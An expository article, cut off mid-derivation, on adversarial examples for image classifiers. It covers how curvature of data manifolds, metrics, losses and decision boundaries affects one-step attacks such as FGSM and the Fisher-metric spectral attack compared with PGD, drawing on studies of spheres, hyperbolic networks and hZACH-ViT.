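# Adversarial examples on curved data manifolds and the reliability of one-step linear attacks

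## Adversarial perturbations, data manifolds and four kinds of curvature

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual setting is image classification. A network labels a photograph correctly, but after the attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels, it gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence, although a person sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found such a change for every image they tried on several networks, and the classifier AlexNet labeled every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich.

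Finding the change means searching over thousands of pixel values at once. The methods that need the least computation assume that the model responds linearly, so they compute one direction at the original image and take a single step along it. This works surprisingly often, but it can fail if the set of natural images, the way of measuring distance, the model's loss or the border between two classes is curved. Anyone who tests a model only with an attack that fails for this reason will wrongly believe the model is robust.

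### The attacker's problem

Write x for the image as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The attacker has a perturbation budget ε and succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ y with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in some stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes: the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Each of the 3,072 pixel values may then move by about 3 per cent of its range. If all of them do, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 1.74, so a budget means nothing until someone states the norm.

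Labels change abruptly and offer no slope to follow, so attackers work with the loss L instead, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker's problem becomes

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined training a robust model as choosing the weights that minimize the average of this maximum. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the reverse problem of finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.

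A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the highest. A failed attack therefore does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Salvatore and colleagues point out that robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is only an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may exist.

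### One-step attacks and PGD

Suppose the loss really were linear around x. With g for its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each pixel,

L(x + δ) = L(x) + gᵀδ,

and gᵀδ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can treat each pixel separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain in loss of ε‖g‖₁,

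where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Under a Euclidean budget the best perturbation points straight along the gradient:

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

This version is called the fast gradient method (FGM). *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the same result for every ℓp norm, with both attacks as special cases. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for a loss that is smooth but not linear, the error in the predicted gain shrinks faster than ε.

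The formulas also show why random noise is much weaker than FGSM. If all slopes have equal size and the signs of δ are random, most of the products cancel, and the typical gain is smaller than FGSM's by a factor of √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which FGSM raised to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. FGSM is not guaranteed to be exact on a deep network, but at the same ε it made one misclassify 89.4 per cent of MNIST test images.

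Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the procedure in small steps. (The name speaks of descent because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss.) From the current point x_t it computes

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

where α is the step size, ∇L(x_t) the gradient at the current point, and Π the projection that returns the result to the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π simply clips every pixel that has strayed too far. Lecture slides by Chan (2020), *Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, describe PGD as a repeated linearisation, which is the useful way to see it here: the loss has to be nearly straight only over one short step, not over the whole budget.

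PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, and careful testers run it several times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence came from experiments on two image datasets, but the conjecture did a great deal to make PGD the standard test.

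### When one straight step is enough

The linear model leaves out how the slopes themselves change. The next term of the Taylor expansion adds this:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the n × n matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Doubling δ doubles the linear term and quadruples the quadratic one. If the gradient is not zero, the linear term dominates when the budget is small enough, and how small depends on H.

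Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value, that is, the strongest bending in any direction. Within a Euclidean budget ε, the quadratic term can add or subtract at most ½λε². FGM therefore gains at least ε‖g‖₂ − ½λε², while no perturbation whatever gains more than ε‖g‖₂ + ½λε². The attack falls short of the best by at most λε², which is negligible against the predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂ when

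λε ≪ ‖g‖₂.

Outside that range, the attack is not guaranteed to work. The loss may bend downwards along the gradient, so that it rises and then falls below its starting value before the step ends. A larger budget then makes the attack worse. The loss may also bend upwards in a direction where the gradient is zero, which FGM ignores. For example, suppose that changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the loss by 0.1δ₁ + 5δ₂². With a budget of 0.1, FGM changes only the first pixel and raises the loss by 0.01, while the same change to the second pixel would have raised it by 0.05. With a budget of 0.001, changing the first pixel is better by a factor of twenty. Cases where adversarial examples lie nearby but the model's gradients don't lead attacks to them are called gradient masking.

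Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged. The scores of such a network are exactly linear within small regions and change slope only where two regions meet, so their second derivatives at a point reveal nothing about the bends further off. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, have a bound that covers this case too. If a step along the gradient should change the output by η, the error is at most

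|η| · max ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖,

with the maximum over all δ no longer than the step, and f now standing for the network's numerical output. In words, the relative error of one step never exceeds the largest relative change in the gradient within reach of it.

They used the bound to prove that one step suffices on two-layer networks with random weights, under mild conditions on the width. For inputs with d dimensions and length √d, the output and its gradient are both of order 1, while the Hessian is of order 1/√d. Ignoring constants, an input with 10,000 dimensions has length 100, a step of length 1 changes the sign of the output, and the gradient stays almost constant until the perturbation is nearly as long as the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to random networks with more layers.

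In trained networks, Mądry and colleagues observed that the perturbations PGD finds line up less with the original gradient as the budget grows, and that some even point partly against it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images for three versions of one small network. The normally trained version mostly failed right after the first update, from a random start and with a step of a quarter of the budget. The other two were trained on PGD examples, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. The gradients at the first two points of the attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the ε = 0.1 version and 0.20 in the ε = 0.2 version, where 1 means the same direction. The ε = 0.2 version was also far more robust: when attacked at ε = 0.2, it kept 68 per cent accuracy, against 8 per cent for the ε = 0.1 version. These results come from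 a single small architecture on an easy dataset, but they suggest that the linear approximation may be good on models that clearly aren't robust and poor on the ones whose robustness people want to measure.

### Two early explanations

Szegedy and colleagues regarded a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They tentatively compared these examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

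A linear classifier has no pockets, yet in their own experiments on MNIST, one dropped to zero accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel, close to the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, who included two of the earlier team, drew the opposite conclusion, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If the weights of a linear model have average size m, an FGSM perturbation changes its output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs. This grows with n while the change to each input stays at ε, so in high dimensions many invisible changes add up to a large one. They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train, and they counted the success of FGSM as evidence.

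Several papers dispute the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed instead that the boundary between classes is tilted relative to the data and so passes close to it. Salvatore and colleagues note that PGD beats FGSM, which it should not do if networks were simply linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the explanation directly by counting the linear regions that a straight path crosses. Paths in the FGSM direction crossed more regions than random paths did, which the paper treats as falsifying the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a path may cross many boundaries between regions with the gradient barely changing at each, and only the total change in the gradient matters in the bound of Bubeck and colleagues.

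Other researchers have proposed high input dimension as a cause of adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable when data are spread widely enough, and a reply that they are avoidable when each class occupies a small enough region. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still found no consensus on the cause.

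### Data manifolds and the distances on them

Very few possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs. The manifold hypothesis is that natural inputs lie on or near a smooth set, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 20 dimensions, out of 3,072. Such a set is generally curved, and describing movement along it requires some terms from differential geometry. A circle of radius R in the plane, which is a one-dimensional set in a two-dimensional space, illustrates most of them.

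The tangent space at a point contains all directions in which one can set off without leaving the manifold at once:

T_xM = all velocities γ′(0) of paths γ on the manifold M with γ(0) = x.

On the circle it is the tangent line.

A Riemannian metric gives a length to each of these directions, and the rule may differ from point to point:

length of v at x = √(vᵀG(x)v),

where G(x) is a symmetric matrix. If G(x) is the identity matrix, this is Euclidean length.

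A geodesic is the counterpart of a straight line. It is locally the shortest path, where the length of a path is the sum of its small steps under the metric:

length of γ = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt.

On a globe the geodesics are the great circles that aircraft follow, and on a circle they are simply arcs.

The exponential map takes a starting point and a velocity and follows the geodesic for one unit of time:

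exp_x(v) = γ(1), where γ is the geodesic with γ(0) = x and γ′(0) = v.

In flat space exp_x(v) is x + v, the step that FGSM and FGM take. On the circle the two differ, because a straight step of length s along the tangent ends about s²/(2R) outside the circle. The error again grows with the square of the step, and for R = 1 and s = 0.1 it is about 0.005. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) uses the exponential map to state the attacker's problem in a curved space and describes the ordinary one-step attack as the approximation exp_x(v) ≈ x + v.

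A pullback metric measures a change to the input of some function by the change it causes in the output. If J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and G_out is the metric on the outputs, then

G_in(x) = J(x)ᵀ G_out J(x).

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) apply this to an image generator, which turns short lists of numbers into pictures, in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. Two inputs are then far apart if the pictures change a great deal along the path between them. The same construction can be applied to a classifier, where it measures a change to an image by how far the predicted probabilities move. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) do this in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, using Fisher information to measure changes in the probabilities. They object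 that many earlier attacks assume a flat input space. A classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, so many directions have length zero under such a metric, which means that moving along them does not change the prediction to first order.

### Four things that bear the name curvature

Papers on adversarial examples use the word for at least four properties, and do not always say which.

| Name | What bends | When it is zero |
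|---|---|---|
| Data-manifold curvature | The set of natural inputs inside the input space | The tangent space points the same way everywhere |
| Metric curvature | Distances in the input space under a metric that the network induces | Some choice of coordinates makes the metric constant |
| Loss curvature | The loss as a function of the input | The Hessian H is zero |
| Boundary curvature | The surface on which two classes score equally | The surface is a flat plane, or a line in two dimensions |

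Data-manifold curvature and metric curvature are the easiest to confuse. A paper map of the world is a flat set, but if it is labelled with the true distances between cities, its metric is curved, because no stretching of the flat sheet will make all those distances agree with a ruler. A sheet rolled into a tube is a curved set with a flat metric, because rolling it does not change distances along the paper. Tron and colleagues motivate their work by observing that data lie on a curved manifold, but they compute the curvature of the metric that the classifier induces. The two curvatures can be unrelated, because retraining the classifier changes its metric but not the data.

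One example shows several of these curvatures. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with points on the right half in class A and points on the left half in class B, and logistic regression uses the horizontal coordinate as its score. The data manifold has curvature 1 everywhere. The boundary is the vertical line through the centre, so its curvature is zero. The metric curvature is also zero, because the prediction depends on only one coordinate and a one-dimensional scale can stretch but not curve. The loss is curved, with a second derivative of about 0.24 in the horizontal direction at a score of 0.5. The gradient still gives FGM the best direction at any budget, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. A small quadratic term is therefore sufficient for one step to work, but not necessary.

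Conversely, the decision boundary can be curved while the data manifold is flat. An example is data on a straight line with a classifier that separates points inside a circle from points outside it.

Whether the curvature of the data manifold matters depends on how the attacker may move a point. The classifier puts the point at 60 degrees on the first circle in class A. An attacker who may move it anywhere in the plane reaches the boundary by moving it 0.5 to the left, where no data lie. An attacker who must stay on the circle reaches the boundary at the top of the circle, a Euclidean distance of 0.518 from the starting point. An attacker who approximates the circle by its tangent line at the starting point has to move the point 0.577. With a budget of 0.55, the tangent step stops short of the boundary and the point looks safe, although an adversarial example on the circle lies within the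 budget.

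## Attacks on spheres and hyperbolic spaces, where the curvature is known

The circle example has a high-dimensional version with trained networks. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere, with radius 1, is one class, and the outer sphere, with radius 1.3, is the other. Unlike with photographs, the equation of the data manifold is known, so an attacker can stay exactly on it, and every point on it has an indisputable label.

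### Errors that random testing missed

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. It then classified 20 million fresh points, half from each sphere, without error. They then searched for errors by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps of size 0.01, rescaling the point after each step to return it to its sphere.

The attack succeeded in finding errors close to random points on the inner sphere. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors lay on the data manifold, contrary to a popular explanation at the time that adversarial examples lie off it. The attack found no errors below 100 dimensions.

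A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network is right everywhere if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If one of them is 1.2, the network misclassifies the point where that axis meets the inner sphere. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, however, so its sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and the bad values cancel out. After training on a million points, most of the αᵢ were outside the range, although the estimated error rate was no higher than about 10⁻¹¹.

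With unlimited training points, the same network got every αᵢ right and had no adversarial examples, so the spheres do not make errors inevitable. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. The average loss was still falling, but the network had become worse on a few rare points.

### From the error rate to the nearest error

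Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and d the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model with μ of at most one half satisfies

d ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n ),

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof starts from a 1977 theorem that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut) has the greatest average distance from the other points. The rest of the proof calculates this distance for caps. In high dimensions, any coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so almost all of the sphere lies close to any given equator. For n = 500, a cap that holds 1 per cent of the sphere begins only 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10 from its equator, which is roughly the average distance from a point on the sphere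 to the cap. Doubling that distance would require lowering the error rate to about two in a million.

Sixty networks with three architectures, one of them eight layers deep with 29 million parameters, made errors about as far from typical points as this limit allows for their error rates. Networks can therefore become much more robust on this dataset only by making fewer errors.

The theorem applies to any model that makes some errors, but it relies on the strong assumption that the data are uniform on a sphere with nearly as many dimensions as the space around it. The result comes mostly from the high dimension rather than the curvature, since a normal distribution in high-dimensional flat space concentrates in much the same way.

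### Whether images behave like the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the theorem applies unchanged to MNIST. They constructed a set that holds 1 per cent of the MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7 per cent, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a far more robust classifier than the one they trained.

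Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made this kind of search systematic by looking for sets of images that grow as little as possible when expanded to include everything within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found a set holding 14 per cent of the images that grew to 29 per cent. The robustly trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 13 per cent ordinarily and 53 per cent under attack. Concentration cannot account for the gap between 29 and 53 per cent. On MNIST the gap was small, with the expanded set at 8 per cent and the network's error under attack at 11 per cent. Such a set proves only that the data allow a more robust classifier, which training may never find.

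Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class occupies a small enough region. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests this condition on photographs at several resolutions by fitting a box around each class. If the volume of the box is e^(−λn), the average λ for pictures of vegetable seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The estimate relies on thousands of altered copies of a few hundred photographs, but the trend was the same in all three datasets. When λ is this large, a well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it gives no information.

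Attacks still became easier at higher resolution when measured by the change per pixel value. For a classifier built on the vision model CLIP, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the seed pictures fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation roughly doubled. Whether high resolution makes a model more fragile therefore depends on the norm. The sphere theorem cannot settle the question for images, because they do not satisfy its assumptions.

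### How to take a step on a known manifold

On a sphere an attacker can carry out the whole procedure by hand. Let x be a point on the unit sphere and g the gradient of the loss there. The part of g that points straight out of the sphere is useless to an attacker who has to stay on it, so the attacker first removes it:

g_tan = (I − xxᵀ)g = g − (xᵀg)x.

*Adaptive Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds with Nonnegative Curvature* (2025) gives this projection together with the exponential map. With u for g_tan scaled to length 1, a geodesic step of length t ends at

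exp_x(tu) = x cos t + u sin t.

A cheaper way is to step straight along the tangent and divide by the length of the result:

(x + tu) / √(1 + t²).

Both points lie on the same great circle, but the step that takes less computation covers an angle of only arctan t rather than t, as *Convergence Analysis of Riemannian Stochastic Approximation Schemes* (2020) shows. At the step size of 0.01 that Gilmer and colleagues used, the two angles differ by less than a millionth. At t = 0.83 the angles are 0.69 and 0.83, so a single large step falls well short of the distance the attacker intended.

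Gilmer and colleagues went straight from the ordinary gradient step to the rescaling. *Keep your distance* (2025) calls this shortcut "ill-defined" because the theory behind projected gradient descent requires a convex set, and the surface of a sphere isn't convex. The shortcut does little harm when the steps are tiny, but it can be inefficient. The two classes differ only in their distance from the centre, so a good classifier's gradient points mostly outward, and the rescaling undoes most of each step.

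Leaving out the return altogether is a more serious mistake. A tangent step of length t from the inner sphere lands at radius

√(1 + t²).

Setting this equal to 1.3 gives t = √0.69 ≈ 0.83. The attacked point then lies on the outer sphere, which belongs to the other class. A perfect classifier therefore changes its answer, and a program that compares this answer with the original label wrongly counts a success. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the spheres, at radius 1.15, changes its answer sooner, at t ≈ 0.57. At t = 0.18, the distance at which Gilmer and colleagues found real errors, the drift is only 0.016, or about a twentieth of the gap. Whether a tangent step is good enough therefore depends on how the drift, roughly t²/2, compares with the distance to the other class.

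### When the exact geodesic matters

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, compared the same kinds of step in a different task. They trained small networks to learn a numerical function on a surface in three dimensions and added random noise to the training inputs. Ambient noise can point in any direction. Tangent noise keeps only the component along the tangent plane, and geodesic noise uses the exponential map to bring that component back onto the surface. Brownian noise moves over the surface in many tiny random steps.

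On the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, ambient noise did not change the error. Tangent noise cut the error to 62 per cent of its no-noise level, geodesic noise to 47 per cent and Brownian noise to 46 per cent. On the sphere, tangent, geodesic and Brownian noise all left the error within 2 per cent of the no-noise level, and the differences between them were well within the uncertainty. Jacobsen and colleagues also report gains on a dented sphere, but these are smaller than the error bars.

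The exact geodesic helped on the roll, which has zero metric curvature like any rolled-up sheet, but not on the sphere, which has the same positive curvature everywhere. The effect of a straight step depends on how soon it leaves the surface and what lies there. On the roll, the step heads towards the next layer of the spiral, where the function may have a very different value, while on the sphere it ends in empty space just above the starting region.

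The type of noise mattered less when the steps were small. On the dented sphere, geodesic and Brownian noise worked across a wide range of noise levels, whereas results with ambient and tangent noise were more sensitive to the level chosen. These experiments used random noise, but an attacker picks the worst direction, so a surface that is harmless on average could still cause an attack to go in the wrong direction. Outside toy problems, the surface also has to be estimated from data, which adds errors.

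### FGM and PGD in hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, and the volume of a ball in it grows exponentially with the radius. The number of branches in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so some researchers have networks represent hierarchical data in hyperbolic space.

The usual model is the Poincaré ball. For curvature −c it consists of all points with c‖x‖² < 1, and it multiplies the length of a small step at x by

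λ(x) = 2 / (1 − c‖x‖²).

This factor is 2 at the centre and grows without limit towards the rim. van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks*, adapted FGM by replacing the straight step with the exponential map:

x_adv = exp_x( α∇L(x) ), with α = ε / ( λ(x)‖∇L(x)‖ ).

The choice of α makes the hyperbolic distance between x and x_adv exactly ε. From the centre the map is simple:

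exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) · v / (√c‖v‖).

Because tanh never reaches 1, the point can't leave the ball. For other starting points, the formula also uses Möbius addition, the hyperbolic replacement for adding vectors. With c = 1 and a budget of 1, an attack moves a point at the centre a Euclidean distance of 0.46, but it can move a point at radius 0.9 outward by only 0.06. Hyperbolic PGD repeats this step, each time projecting the result back to within hyperbolic distance ε of the original point.

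The factor λ(x) is the same in all directions, so the hyperbolic attack starts in the same direction as ordinary FGM but then follows a geodesic instead of a straight line. van Spengler and colleagues compared the two attacks, with the same hyperbolic budget, on a simple classifier with four classes of points in a disc. The hyperbolic attack tended to be stronger where the gradient pointed towards the centre, and ordinary FGM where it pointed outward. Ordinary FGM reduced accuracy more with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the hyperbolic attack reduced it more with a loss that lowers the highest score. Following a geodesic uses the budget efficiently, but the loss need not keep rising along it, so accounting correctly for the curvature of the metric does not solve the problem of curvature in the loss.

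On images, the hyperbolic attack gave almost the same results as the ordinary one. Van Spengler and colleagues attacked Poincaré ResNets, image classifiers with hyperbolic layers throughout, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These networks first map the three colour values of each pixel into a ball with c = 0.1. If the values run from 0 to 1, λ stays between 2 and about 2.7 and barely changes within a small budget, which is why the results were so similar. Under attack, the hyperbolic networks more often mistook dogs for cats, while the flat ones more often mistook trucks for ships. Because matching the attack to the network's geometry did not remove these differences, van Spengler and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of network learn different patterns.

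They also found the 32-layer hyperbolic network notably more robust than its flat counterpart under one-step attacks, and reported nearly identical results under PGD. The PGD result is hard to reconcile with *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (Jo, Yang and Kim, 2025), in which the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, kept 54 per cent accuracy under FGSM but only 8 per cent under PGD, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two studies used different training runs and norms, but an advantage measured with a one-step attack may well disappear under a properly tuned iterative attack.

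Jo and colleagues use hyperbolic geometry in the network's internal representation, where distance from the centre is supposed to encode the level in a hierarchy and angle the meaning within a level. Their attack, AGSM, first runs FGSM as a trial and records how the representation moves. It discards the radial part of that movement, which points towards or away from the centre. Then it computes, at the original image, which pixel changes would produce the remaining angular part, and takes a signed step in that direction. On CIFAR-100, moving only the radial part left accuracy at 53.4 per cent, the same as without an attack, while moving only the angular part reduced it to 25.6. FGSM reduced it to 19.7 and AGSM to 13.9.

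On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AGSM lowered accuracy to 42 per cent, 13 points below FGSM, but ordinary PGD was still much stronger. AGSM also needs two gradient computations, so two steps of PGD would be a fairer comparison than FGSM. It isn't clear that the gain has much to do with curvature. In the Poincaré networks, AGSM splits the movement with ordinary vector arithmetic in a flat tangent space, and one could do the same in any network whose classifier depends mainly on angles.

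### Curvature or saturation in hZACH-ViT

*Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of curvature. hZACH-ViT is a small image classifier with about 250,000 parameters. Its backbone turns an image into a list of 64 numbers, and its head uses them to assign the image to a class. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four heads. Three choose the class whose learned reference point is nearest, with distance measured in flat space, on a sphere or in a Poincaré ball. The fourth is an ordinary linear classifier. The researchers trained each version five times on blood cells, skin lesions and scans of organs, with only 50 images per class.

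All attacks used ordinary PGD on the pixels. The strongest used 20 steps, three random starts and two loss functions at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and ran only on images that all four versions had classified correctly. At c = 1, the Poincaré head looked the most robust on every dataset. The difference was clearest on the organ scans, where the attack succeeded on 89 per cent of the images, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for the other heads. But the Poincaré version was also the least accurate on unattacked images in all three datasets.

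Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero then retrained it with c = 0.1, which makes the space less strongly curved but still hyperbolic. In their results below, the clean score is an average over classes with a maximum of 1, and the arrows show the change from c = 1 to c = 0.1.

| Dataset | Clean score | Attack success (%) | Clipped representations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.714 → 0.791 | 93.9 → 94.8 | 40 → 0 |
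| Skin lesions | 0.317 → 0.350 | 97.7 → 98.3 | 47 → 0 |
| Organ scans | 0.405 → 0.504 | 89.7 → 99.3 | 44 → 0 |

The apparent robustness on the organ scans disappeared, and the classifier improved.

In exact arithmetic, c should not limit what the network can do, because rescaling the representations, the reference points and one learned factor can offset any change in c and leave the outputs identical. But computers round, and the program clips every point whose relative radius √c‖z‖ exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁷. By the formula for exp₀, clipping begins at c = 1 when the vector of 64 numbers reaches a length of about 8.4. At c = 0.1, a vector of that length has a relative radius of only 0.99. When Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested the rescaling on the trained networks, no output on the sphere changed by more than about a millionth, but some outputs in the Poincaré ball changed by as much as 0.7.

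Near the rim, tanh is almost flat, so lengthening or shortening the list hardly moves the point. The typical sensitivity in this direction was a few hundred-thousandths at c = 1 and over a thousand times larger at c = 0.1. PGD also took very indirect routes at c = 1, and 40 to 58 per cent of the points along them were clipped. These results suggest partial gradient masking. The gradients had not failed completely, since none was exactly zero and the attack kept getting stronger through all 20 steps.

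Saturation explains the evidence better than curvature does, since on the organ scans a hyperbolic head without clipping was no harder to attack than a flat one. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because clipping was just as common on the blood cells, where removing it changed the success rate by less than one point. The networks with c = 1 and c = 0.1 were also trained separately, which may have changed the backbone in other ways.

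To test the head alone, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero fitted new heads to frozen backbones that they had trained with the linear head. A ten-step attack then succeeded on 97.5 per cent of the images with the Poincaré head, compared with 95.0 for the flat head with reference points, 96.9 for the spherical head and 98.0 for the linear head. Evidently, measuring distances in hyperbolic space does not slow the attack unless the backbone has also been trained with that head. However, some runs of this control included as few as three images, and it covered only the blood cells, whereas the large effect appeared on the organ scans. A more direct test would be to try adversarial examples made for the c = 0.1 network on the c = 1 network, because such an attack does not depend on the saturated gradients.

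## The one-step spectral attack and the Fisher metric

Distances on a sphere or a Poincaré ball don't depend on the classifier trained on it. Zhao and colleagues instead based distance on the classifier's output, so two images are far apart if the classifier gives them very different probabilities. Their one-step spectral attack (OSSA) still takes a single straight step of limited Euclidean length, but chooses the step that is longest under this classifier-based distance.

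### From a change in the prediction to a matrix

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the network gives to class i. A common measure of how far the prediction moves is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(δ) = Σ pᵢ(x) · log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) ),

which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise. The attacker looks for the δ of length ε that makes D as large as possible. Unlike the loss, D does not involve the correct label.

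Write gᵢ for the gradient of −log pᵢ at x, which would be the loss gradient if i were the correct label. The linear term in the expansion of D is then Σ pᵢgᵢᵀδ. It vanishes, because pᵢgᵢ is minus the gradient of pᵢ and the probabilities always add up to 1. The second derivatives of the probabilities cancel for the same reason, which leaves

D(δ) ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = Σ pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ.

G is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input, and it defines the input Fisher metric. The quantity δᵀGδ is the average squared change in log-probabilities, with each class weighted by its probability.

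The δ of fixed length that maximises the quadratic form satisfies Gδ = λδ, so it is an eigenvector of G. It is the one with the largest eigenvalue λ, and a step of length ε along it gives D ≈ ½λε².

The quadratic form has the same value in both directions along an eigenvector, so it cannot determine which way to step. Zhao and colleagues reverse the step if it fails to raise the loss. Tron and colleagues, whose two-step attack extends this one, compare the two endpoints and choose the one where the original class has the lower probability. The exact KL divergence differs between the two directions. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves for a linear two-class classifier that a small step towards the less likely class gives a larger divergence than an equal step away from it, and that the difference grows with the cube of the step size. If the probabilities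 are 0.9 and 0.1 and the step changes the difference between the two class scores by 1, the divergence is 0.059 towards the boundary and 0.035 away from it, while the quadratic form gives 0.045 for both.

Although the expansion goes to second order, G contains only first derivatives. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If J is the Jacobian of the scores, then

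G = Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J,

a form that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, also use. The middle factor accounts for the curved relation between scores and probabilities. Nothing in the formula describes how the scores themselves bend. A network whose scores change slope just beyond x has the same G at x as one whose scores are linear everywhere, so the spectral attack can go wrong over a long step for much the same reason as FGM.

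### Two classes, and then three

Because Σ pᵢgᵢ = 0, the gradients gᵢ are linearly dependent and span at most C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes. The rank of G is therefore at most C − 1, as *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) and *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) both prove. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input Fisher metric thus assigns zero length to at least 3,063 of the 3,072 independent directions.

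With two classes, g₂ = −(p₁/p₂)g₁, and so

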